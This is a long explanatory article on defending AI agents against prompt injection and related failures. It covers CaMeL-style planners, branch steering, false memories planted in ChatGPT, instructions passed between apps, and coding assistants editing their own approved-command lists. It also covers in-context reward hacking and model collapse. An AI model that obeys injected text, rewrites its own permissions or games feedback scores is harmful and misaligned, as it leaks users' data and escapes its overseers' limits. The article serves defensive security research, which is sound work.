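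An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but can influence which of its branches runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their demonstration, an advertisement contains a picture of a cookie notice. The plan, like almost any plan for using the web, includes a branch for closing cookie notices. The quarantined model detects one and returns the coordinates of its button, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site using only steps in the approved plan.

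The researchers tried two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and failed when the advertisement's code also described a cookie notice. The other asked a second model to confirm the first one's answer, but it couldn't reliably catch false notices without also blocking many real ones. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels, which made the first model return plausible but wrong answers, also got past the second. These attacks require the attacker to roughly predict the plan, which is easy for cookie notices and much harder for something like a bank transfer, where several false readings would have to fit together. The tests also left out CaMeL's policies, because a policy about clicks is of little use unless something else establishes what is being clicked.

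### Whether the separation has to lie outside the model

All these designs put the boundary in ordinary code and assume that a model can't keep instructions and data apart by itself. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that assumption. They consider a model that receives trusted instructions s and untrusted text u. It makes certain control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. They require that these decisions depend on what u means but not on how it is written:

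if u and u′ have the same meaning, then D(s, u) = D(s, u′),

where D gives the probability of each decision. Their theorem states that training and filtering inside the model can't guarantee this. The argument has three parts:

- *The model can't always tell where text came from.* The smallest possible error in guessing the source of an internal representation, if both sources are equally common, is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representation and 0 if they can't be told apart. With a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.
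- *Untrusted text reaches the decisions.* The model has to take the text into account to be of any use, and it does so through the same computation that produces its decisions.
- *Training covers only some wordings.* People can express a request in endless ways, including other languages and encodings. Good behaviour on a finite number of them doesn't certify the rest.

The theorem assumes that instructions and data go through the same layers, that no permanent mark of origin separates them, that control decisions come from those layers, and that only training enforces the requirement. It therefore does not cover models that process the two kinds of text in separate networks, models in which a fixed mask stops untrusted text from reaching control decisions, or systems such as CaMeL, in which outside code makes the decisions. The first two would put the separation inside the model. So even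 if the theorem is right, it shows that training alone is not enough, but it does not show that the boundary has to lie outside the model.

The proof also establishes less than the title suggests. Its last step wrongly infers that the requirement fails for some wording from the fact that training doesn't certify every wording. A model could behave consistently without anyone being able to certify it. The requirement also differs from resisting prompt injection, since an assistant that obeys every order in every email, however the order is phrased, meets it perfectly.

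Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE, a method that represents the same word differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, as an example of the separation they want. By their own argument, though, knowing where text came from doesn't stop it from influencing a decision. ASIDE may make a model much better at ignoring injected orders, but it offers no guarantee without a further restriction. Their experiments add little support. Two small models refused all five attacks the researchers tried. Only the length and wording of the answers changed, which the researchers concede doesn't violate their requirement.

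A better reason to put the boundary in code is that other defences have failed under attack. An August 2026 article in the security trade publication SC World cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all twelve defences they tested. A model with reliable internal separation may still be possible, but developers can't count on one today.

### Tasks whose steps are in untrusted text

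Separating the models causes the most difficulty when the user wants the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. If an accountant asks it to pay a bill using the amount and payee in an attached file, the planner might manage this with variables. But if the user asks it to do whatever the landlord requests in an email, the planner can't write a plan without reading the email. Once it has read the email, the conversation is untrusted and the policy blocks any payment.

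Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on data the assistant finds along the way. The steps depend on such data in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. The researchers also found that most of Fides's failures were intended, because the policy blocked a transaction after the assistant had read a file of instructions. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made the conversation untrusted by looking up a list of Slack channels it didn't need.

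In one task that succeeded, the user asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transactions' descriptions but showed their dates and amounts, which counted as trusted. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This broke no rule, but a person would have checked the description first.

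Developers can recover some of these tasks by giving the quarantined model a fixed list of actions. If it can only choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email, an outsider can influence only which of the three it picks, which is about 1.6 bits of control. This works for requests that developers can foresee. Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks that seem to depend on data can be planned in advance if the planner anticipates enough situations, and their long plans partly support this.

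AgentDojo may also understate the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, everyday life and the programming site GitHub. Its tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, such as those in a project's installation guide. An assistant that treats all such instructions as data, and never follows them, would be safe from injection but would often fail at the task.

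### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a paper by researchers from companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft, accepts this loss. It argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and that developers should restrict what each agent can do. It sets out six ways of doing so and applies them to ten example applications:

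- *Action selector.* The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.
- *Plan, then execute.* The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. That text can change the content of an email, for instance, but can't add another email to the list.
- *Map-reduce.* A separate call to a model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice, and a later step combines the answers. A malicious document can falsify only its own entry.
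- *Dual LLM.* This is Willison's design, in which the planner handles outside text only through variables.
- *Code, then execute.* The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL.
- *Context minimisation.* The program removes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose. For example, after turning a customer's question into a database query, it can delete the question before a model writes up the results.

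The action selector is the safest design and the least capable. It suits a customer-service program that opens the right page of a website, but not an assistant that has to find Bob's document, a task that requires using the result of one action in the next.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Labels and interpreters take a lot of engineering, but a developer can apply Willison's *lethal trifecta* rule by looking at a list of an agent's abilities. Data theft becomes possible when an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside, so a developer should remove at least one of the three. Copilot had all three when EchoLeak worked, although its designers probably hadn't thought of loading an image as communication.

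Meta published a broader version, the *Agents Rule of Two*, on 31 October 2025. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, notes that it draws on his trifecta and on an earlier rule from the team behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any session that runs without human approval: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or data, and changing state or communicating externally. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule covers damage, such as deleting files on an injected order, as well as theft.

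Sending Bob his document involves all three properties if outsiders can edit the notes. Under the Rule of Two, a person would have to supervise every such request. If someone has written a good policy, CaMeL would ask only when the address was unfamiliar, so it would interrupt the user less.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads web pages and can post messages but has no access to anything private could still spread an attacker's text under its owner's name. In a talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, called both rules helpful heuristics rather than complete defences. He said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties.

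Labels can also turn the trifecta into a check that runs while the agent works. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a coding assistant that can read both public and private repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects. In a known attack, a stranger posts a request in a public repository, and the assistant copies private code into a public reply. With labels, the assistant may read both the request and the private code, but the software then stops it from posting publicly. The software doesn't interrupt the assistant if it works only in public repositories or only in private ones.

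### What developers can use

An SC World article by an employee of the security company Sophos found that no mainstream agent program, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The author advises companies to assume that attackers will take control of the model, and to limit the damage with measures such as sandboxes, separate storage for passwords and restrictions on outgoing traffic.

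Microsoft's article qualifies this finding a little. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch the checks on, and they cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server. The assistant keeps a single label for the whole conversation, so it is more like the simple loop with policy checks, which completed the fewest tasks on AgentDojo, than like Fides. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, goes further and can put untrusted results into variables and query them with a quarantined model, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

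To add another tool to Microsoft's experimental gateway, developers must supply a description of its output format, a function that labels its results, and a policy, which can be a built-in one. Simple defaults reduce this work but can be wrong. GitHub's server labels everything from public repositories as untrusted and everything from private ones as trusted. If an employee saves a supplier's document in a private repository, the server labels any instructions hidden in it as trusted too.

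## ChatGPT's memory and coding assistants' settings: output that is stored and read again

CaMeL and Fides track untrusted text while an assistant works on a single request. Many assistants also save notes between conversations, and a note the model wrote after reading a stranger's web page can affect its answers weeks later. Coding assistants similarly keep settings files that list what they may do without asking. Memories and settings are both persistent state that the software treats as the user's own wishes, so a model that can write to them can change what the software treats as the user's wishes.

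### SpAIware: a false memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024 and rolled it out widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model saves a memory by calling a tool, either when the user asks or when something seems worth keeping. *HackedGPT*, a report by the security company Tenable, explains that the software adds the saved memories to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede every conversation.

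In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could get text into this memory. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog, describes the attack, which had three stages:

| Stage | What happened | After the fix of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Write | ChatGPT read a page with planted instructions and saved a memory that the page dictated | Still possible |
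| Later read | Every new conversation started with that memory in the prompt | Unchanged, because the feature works this way |
| Leak | The model put the user's messages into the address of an invisible image, which the Mac app requested | Largely blocked |

The leak used the same kind of automatic image request as EchoLeak did a year later. Rehberger had reported this technique to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on web addresses, but only to the website. The check ran on the user's side, so each app needed its own copy, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 without one. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole attack, and in September OpenAI released a Mac app that blocked the image requests.

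This false memory put an outsider's text into every later prompt, while a wrong answer usually matters for only one conversation. OpenAI's decision in May makes some sense if a false memory is treated as just another wrong answer. But false memories can do harm even without a leak. For example, a memory that the user's bank has a new telephone number would mislead the user. Rehberger advised people to review their saved memories regularly, because false ones could still be written.

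If memories count as protected state, an assistant that writes its own can't satisfy noninterference, as with the archive of weather bulletins. Its designers can still control whose text may cause a write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies SpAIware partly as a failure of tamper resistance, because ChatGPT let third-party text change its memories, which it presumably relied on as a trusted record of the user's preferences.

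### A browsing model that passed instructions on

OpenAI put a barrier between web pages and the user's memories. ChatGPT uses a second model to open web pages. This model identifies itself as SearchGPT and can't see the memories or the rest of the user's context. The design resembles the Dual LLM pattern. Tenable reported in November 2025 that instructions from web pages still reached ChatGPT through the conversation history.

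In one test, the researchers put an instruction in the comments under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed the instruction and ended its summary with a new one, addressed to ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation history, so when the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the new instruction among its own earlier replies and followed it. A fault in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks could hide the added text from the user. In the same way, SearchGPT could get ChatGPT to save a memory, which carried the attack into later conversations.

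Willison had warned of this failure when he proposed the Dual LLM pattern. OpenAI's barrier protected confidentiality in one direction, because SearchGPT couldn't leak memories it had never read, but it didn't protect the integrity of what ChatGPT read. A stricter version could show the summary to the user and keep it out of ChatGPT's prompt, but then the user couldn't ask ChatGPT follow-up questions about the page.

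It is only partly clear which of these flaws have been fixed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* says that the company sent OpenAI the details on 30 December 2024, asked for updates six times by mid-March 2025, and had no fix to announce when it published the advisory. The November report says that the two companies had since fixed some of the vulnerabilities, but that several demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5. Its screenshots show the blog-comment attack on ChatGPT 5, but the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o.

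### How often a false memory takes effect

A demonstration shows that an attack can work once. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often each stage works. They write M for the stored memories, U for the user's message together with any attached document, and W for whatever decides what to save. After one conversation the memory becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later conversation, a search R picks out the relevant memories and the model G writes its answer y from them:

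y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The attacker controls only the document inside U. For the attack to succeed, the false memory has to get through W, R has to retrieve it, and G has to act on it. If these steps succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the attack would work about half the time.

To test whether models would save false memories, the researchers made 700 pairs, each combining a false memory with a realistic document such as a news article, a legal filing or code. In 500 pairs the memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was about actions, such as where to upload files. The researchers used one model to draft a reusable piece of attack text and another to criticise its failures. They counted a false memory as saved only if the saved version meant what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet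 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 about actions.

Separate tests of the later stages used 400 of the memories, in fresh conversations without the original document. When a model retrieved a false memory about actions, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's introduction gives this same range for retrieval, so the figure is somewhat uncertain. In tests of the complete chain, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0–73.9% of tests, and its actions in up to 66% of the tests most closely related to the planted goal.

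Testing the stages separately shows where a defence works, but the figures for later stages can mislead on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false memories about actions in only 7.5% of cases, so the attack could not have succeeded more often than that even if the model had retrieved and obeyed every one. Refusing to save false memories seems to be the most effective way to stop the attack, and models evidently differ a great deal in how often they refuse. The researchers also found that defences against saving false memories were brittle when attackers adapted to them.

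*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an assistant writes to its memory. It joins tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences in which the assistant starts each task with an empty prompt and whatever its memory supplies. The attacker's only action is to add text to a single tool result. In the paper's example, an email claims that the user likes to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An assistant without a memory might leak one invoice, but an assistant with one may forward every later invoice too.

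They distinguish between *persistence*, when the assistant retrieves the original false entry, and *propagation*, when the false information spreads to new entries. For example, an assistant that forwards an invoice because of a false entry may save a record of doing so, which then looks like evidence of the user's habit. Deleting the original entry would leave that record in place.

Two measures show how often an attack has any effect and how much effect it has. *Behavioural reach* is the share of sequences in which the attacker's goal happens at least once after the text is planted. Task-level reach is the share of later tasks in which it happens. If the assistant forwards one invoice in each of five sequences out of ten, and every sequence has 20 later tasks, the behavioural reach is 50% but the task-level reach is 2.5%. All five memory systems in the study were susceptible, to very different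 degrees. Tailoring the planted text to a particular system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

How a system stores text seems to explain part of the difference. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and false memories corrupted between 55% and 67% of the outcomes. Systems that kept text intact did worst, while systems that summarised it or broke it into separate facts lost some of the attacker's wording. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user's messages.

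How an agent loads its memory also affects how easy it is to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and finds Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes has looser rules for what it saves, and it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whether or not the memory is relevant. The paper concludes that agents which write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". A comparison of two agents isn't enough to show that the relationship is proportional, but it is plausible that writing and retrieving more freely increases the risk, because the same habits make a memory useful.

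### Apps that share one conversation

Text can also pass from one company's software to another's within a single conversation. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in October 2025, and its catalogue grew from 122 apps in December to 888 the following May. An app can supply flights, hotels or a calendar, and the model calls the ones a request requires. All the apps a user connects share one conversation history, so the model can take a departure time from the flight app and enter it in the calendar.

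*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) shows how an app can misuse the shared history. A user asks a malicious sightseeing app for viewpoints near Tokyo and gets a genuine list. The app also posts a message to the model saying that the user actually needs hotels in Osaka. When the user later asks for a hotel, the model has the hotel app search in Osaka. The hotel app did nothing wrong, but the user will probably blame it or assume ChatGPT made a mistake.

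The sightseeing app posted its message through a documented function. Seventy-five apps used that function, for example to ask the model to summarise results. The researchers also found undocumented options that hid the message from the user and gave it the same priority as OpenAI's instructions. The attack worked without these options, and the researchers found no outside app using them among those whose code they could read. OpenAI had not blocked the options when the paper appeared.

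The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models in the study, although GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording. The researchers used their own apps, including a hotel app with just one tool, and they report whether each attack succeeded but not how often. The results therefore show that the barrier is missing, but they are little evidence of how often a real attack would work. The researchers also note that ChatGPT might save the planted message as a memory, which would then outlast the conversation and even the removal of the app, but they didn't test this.

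Removing the function wouldn't help much, since an app's ordinary results enter the same history. Wang and colleagues instead sketch a design in which each app gets a separate history and a mediator checks what returns to the main one. They note that the text could manipulate the mediator, which would have to be a model because checking free text requires understanding it. An operating system, by contrast, can check a structured message against fixed rules without acting on its contents.

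This limit applies much less to structured results than to prose. A hotel app could return names, dates and prices in fixed fields that ordinary code can check, as CaMeL does with values from meeting notes. That would stop a hotel listing from carrying an instruction about future searches, but it wouldn't catch a false price. Fixed fields would also rule out some uses that need free text, such as comparing reviews from two apps.

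*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how shared infrastructure also broke the isolation of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### Settings that the assistant could edit

A coding assistant reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer can keep a list of commands that the assistant may run without asking. In Amp, Sourcegraph's coding assistant, this list was in a settings file that the assistant itself could edit. An attacker who planted text in something Amp read could therefore get it to approve new commands or connect to the attacker's server, and so run unauthorised code. GitHub Copilot had the same kind of flaw (CVE-2025-53773).

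The software in such a case checks every action against the list, and the check may have no bugs, but the assistant can edit the list that restricts it. Suppose there are 20 commands and the programmer has approved three harmless ones. If the assistant can edit the list, it can choose among 2²⁰ possible lists, about a million, which is a channel of 20 bits in a single step. The programmer then has to rely on the assistant to follow the original list, which the list was meant to make unnecessary.

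The mistake is easy to make because settings look like any other file in a project, and editing files is the assistant's job. Operating systems have long been able to guard against a similar confusion by marking a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that a program can't receive data from outside and then run it as code. Similarly, the assistant should not be able to change a file that grants permissions.

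The problem affects more than two products. Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2026 that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, had described attacks in which an agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox. He added that lists of approved commands sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed a simple network test without asking, and an attacker could use the test to leak secrets. Preventing an assistant from editing its list of approved commands is therefore not enough if the list includes unsafe ones.

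### What the remedies cost

*Storing nothing* removes the return path. ChatGPT users can turn memory off or start a temporary chat that doesn't use it. They have to repeat their preferences each time, which is tolerable for occasional questions. Storing nothing is much less practical for an agent that works on a project for weeks, because its prompt has limited room and it needs somewhere to keep what no longer fits. Even with memory off, the assistant may reread text planted in the user's emails and documents.

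*Source labels* let the assistant keep its memories but restrict how it uses some of them. Each memory has a record of where it came from, and a policy might allow a memory from a web page to influence a restaurant suggestion but not where the assistant sends files. These labels can spread too widely, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. As in Fides, anything the model makes from several sources must carry all their labels. If a memory system condenses 20 items into one summary and each has a 10% chance of containing outside text, the summary has only a 12% chance of being free of it. Before long, the policy would treat nearly everything as untrusted.

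Designers can let a person or a rule make an exception for a particular piece of outside text, to be used for a particular purpose. A digital signature might help to justify an exception, for instance for official documentation. But a signature only shows who wrote the text, and that author can still be careless or malicious.

*User approval* suits memories because they are usually short sentences that the user can read. A user should notice a memory about uploading files to an unknown server. It is easier to mistakenly approve a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, one of Pulipaka and colleagues' examples. In some systems, a separate program selects what to save after the model has answered, when the user may no longer be there to approve it. The program could hold new memories until the user returns, but the assistant would then learn more slowly.

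The easiest of these measures is to keep the *settings outside the agent's reach*. The software makes the file read-only for the assistant. The assistant can then no longer configure itself, so a programmer has to make any changes, such as adding a tool, by hand. This protects the list but not the other files, where the assistant may still write something harmful that the list permits.

### Separating the proposer, the approver and the executor

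Accountants have long required that different people request and approve a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, and a gate made of ordinary code allows it, refuses it or asks a person. A separate executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards.

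An approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run, and it works only once. Testing showed that both conditions were necessary. In an earlier version, approval covered a description of the action, so the agent could replace the script after getting approval. When the system checked the bytes immediately before running them, it blocked 90.3% of 31 such tampering cases, up from 61.3%.

Jing tested eight versions on 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks and 117 workable attempts to get a dangerous command past the gate by disguising it. Four of the versions show the trade-off:

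| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 100% |
| Code that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 100% |
| Separate roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| Separate roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The last version refused six of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. These refusals happened because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder and the sandbox didn't. An administrator could presumably prevent some of these refusals without weakening the protection.

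For comparison, Jing gave three models a prompt telling them to require approval before anything dangerous. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let 53 through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let 56 through and GPT-6 Astra let all 59 through. The models refused almost no normal work. Each model judged every case five times, at the setting that should make its answers most predictable, but the five answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time across the three models. The gate applies the same rules to the same action each time, so its decisions don't vary in this way.

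The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent will grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls, and a careful person might have refused many of those. The gate's results use the same convention, so they might also improve if a person answered the requests. The models also judged a smaller sample of cases than the gate.

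The 7.7% needs more caution than the table suggests, because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing re-ran a set of the attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 he could evaluate took effect, or 7.6%. The two percentages nearly match, but the simulation had predicted that different attacks would take effect. Three of the five attacks deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one escaped the sandbox by deleting a file on another disk volume.

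Most of the final improvement came from the sandbox, not from separating the roles. Amp's settings file makes this less surprising. The design relies on the sandbox to prevent the agent from altering the gate, its rules or the log. Using a second model as the approver would add another weakness, because agents that can approve one another's requests may end up approving their own.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who ran the tests on a single Windows computer, and it covers commands, not memories. A memory system could use the same division, with the model proposing a memory and other code deciding whether to save it, but the study's figures don't show how well that would work. An incident during testing shows how hard it is to keep the rules out of reach. While Jing was testing without the sandbox, two of the attack commands reached the live installation through another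 network path and deleted one of its protected files.

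## Outputs that return through the world and through training data

A company can make an assistant's settings read-only and check each memory before saving it, because both are on its own computers. It has much less control over what happens to a post after publication. Readers react to the post, and a program may show their reactions to the model that wrote it. Other people copy the post, and a developer may later train a new model on the copies.

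### Posts that a model revises after seeing how they did

Suppose the river authority posts its bulletins on a social network. Each evening, the program shows the model how often people shared the day's posts and prompts it to write posts that will be shared more the next day. Noninterference still holds for the river levels, but the share counts depend on what the model wrote, and the model may infer from them that alarming bulletins spread further. Its output feeds back through readers' behavior, as happens when people respond to a forecast and change the event it predicts.

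*In-context reward hacking* occurs when a model uses feedback in its prompt to improve a score while performance on the real goal, or something the score leaves out, gets worse. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that a model can still adapt its output through its context and feedback loops.

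The feedback can work in two ways. In *output refinement*, the model keeps rewriting its output to raise the score, as with the bulletins. In *policy refinement*, feedback changes how the model goes about a task. Suppose an agent has to text a flood warning to every household, and the messaging service returns an error because the authority has reached its daily limit. The error might prompt the agent to get round the limit by sending the remaining messages from another department's account, even though the error message contained no instruction to do so.

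In a 2024 experiment, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, according to a summary in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He He and colleagues, 2024). The readers were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real people would have preferred the more toxic tweets.

Jane Pan and colleagues studied a case in which the score itself becomes unreliable. They took 23 personal essays from college applications and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 using a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. This cycle was repeated five times. Human readers scored the essays using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series.

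With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of the model, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the readers'. The model could therefore judge the essays reasonably well until it had taken part in the revisions. The gap between the judge's and readers' scores was also not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. A developer can easily apply this by having a fresh copy of the model do the final scoring.

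GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, which suggested that better models might avoid the problem, but later studies of programming are less encouraging. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for their code. The models couldn't change the tests, so they had to keep a correct program despite being told it failed. Even the latest models in the study often followed the wrong feedback. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeatedly optimise programs using an easily computed performance measure. In 73.8% of the runs on graphics-chip code and 46.8% of those on algorithm problems, the measure improved but performance on the real task didn't.

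The closest recent experiment on social media also changes the model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the reactions of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini. Each model wrote competing posts about a news article, and training reinforced the post that most of the audience preferred. With one of the two training methods, the audience preferred the trained Qwen's posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. For Llama, the audience preferred the trained model's posts 52.4% of the time, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

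El and Zou also tested sales pitches and election messages. Across all three tasks, the behaviour they were checking for increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the only exceptions were in Llama's social media posts. Their abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation that came from a different model, Qwen. Some of the large percentage increases also start from low rates. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose 57.1%, from 0.91% to 1.43%.

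Other evidence suggests that the side effect depends on the audience. Using articles from *The New York Times*, *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that more engaging articles also tended to be more polarising, and that tuning a model for engagement alone could increase polarisation. But *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that 80% of the toxic accounts on a social network of AI agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so a model that learned from those reactions might become more polite.

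### Model collapse in the simplest case

A developer who collects web text to train a model will also collect text that earlier models wrote. *Model collapse* is the deterioration that can follow when each generation of models learns from the output of the previous one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

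A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is enough to show the effect. Suppose a river's highest level each year follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A program draws M values from the distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them, draws M values from that one, and so on. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the distribution under which the drawn values are most probable. Its mean is the sample average x̄, and its variance is

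s² = (1/M) Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

This tends to be too small, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The exact relationship is

Σ(xⱼ − μ)² = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² + M(x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of Mσ², because each of its M terms averages σ². The average of M values has variance σ²/M, so the last term has an expected value of σ². That leaves (M − 1)σ² for the sum in the middle, and dividing by M gives

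E[s²] = (1 − 1/M)σ².

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M, so after k rounds it is (1 − 1/M)ᵏσ². With M = 100 values per round, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. With a million values per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01%.

The estimated probability of a rare event falls much faster than the variance does. A flood that occurs on average once in 100 years under the original distribution is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, the same flood is 3.85 new standard deviations above the mean, and occurs about once in 17,000 years under the fitted distribution.

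The program could divide by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero. The average can stay constant while typical runs shrink. Suppose that each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The expected variance doesn't change, but a run with one increase and one decrease keeps 75% of its variance. After 50 of each, less than a millionth remains. The average stays constant because a few runs have enormous variance.

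Suresh and colleagues also calculate how long a word survives in a simple model of word frequencies. If the word occurs λ times in the original text, it survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After ten rounds, this bound is more than 99.99% for a word that occurred 100 times, but about 10% for a word that occurred once. They conclude that the model could take a very large number of rounds to lose reasonably common words.

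Shumailov and colleagues tested Meta's small language model OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the original articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations, each trained only on text generated by the previous one, lost part of this gain. The loss was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original text. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to write a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

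The models in this test generated text by *beam search*, which looks for highly probable continuations. This probably made the text lose variety faster than ordinary random sampling would have. The researchers also tried penalising repeated phrases, but this roughly doubled the perplexity.

### Adding generated data without discarding real data

In most early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that data accumulate in practice, citing Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion.

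They compare the two cases mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the training set keeps the real data and all earlier generated data, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of it. The batch's noise therefore shifts the fit by 1/i as much as it would alone, and contributes 1/i² as much squared error. The table gives the total squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

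| Training data in round n | Squared error | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generated batch only | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| Newest generated data only, but n times as much | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | about 5.2 |
| Real data and all generated batches | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | about 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Replacing the data instead lets errors build up without limit, as they can from frame to frame in a neural game engine. The middle row shows that if all the real data are gone, a larger training set slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

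The experimental results mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Later models predicted the original kind of story less well when each model's output replaced the stories, but did as well as the first model or better when the researchers kept the stories and all the outputs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" data here means a fixed original collection, not necessarily human writing.

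A model that generates molecular structures also stayed stable when data accumulated, but the error of a model that generates faces still rose slowly, and its faces lost details such as glasses. Bounded error in linear regression therefore doesn't guarantee that every kind of model keeps its variety.

### Which condition resembles actual training

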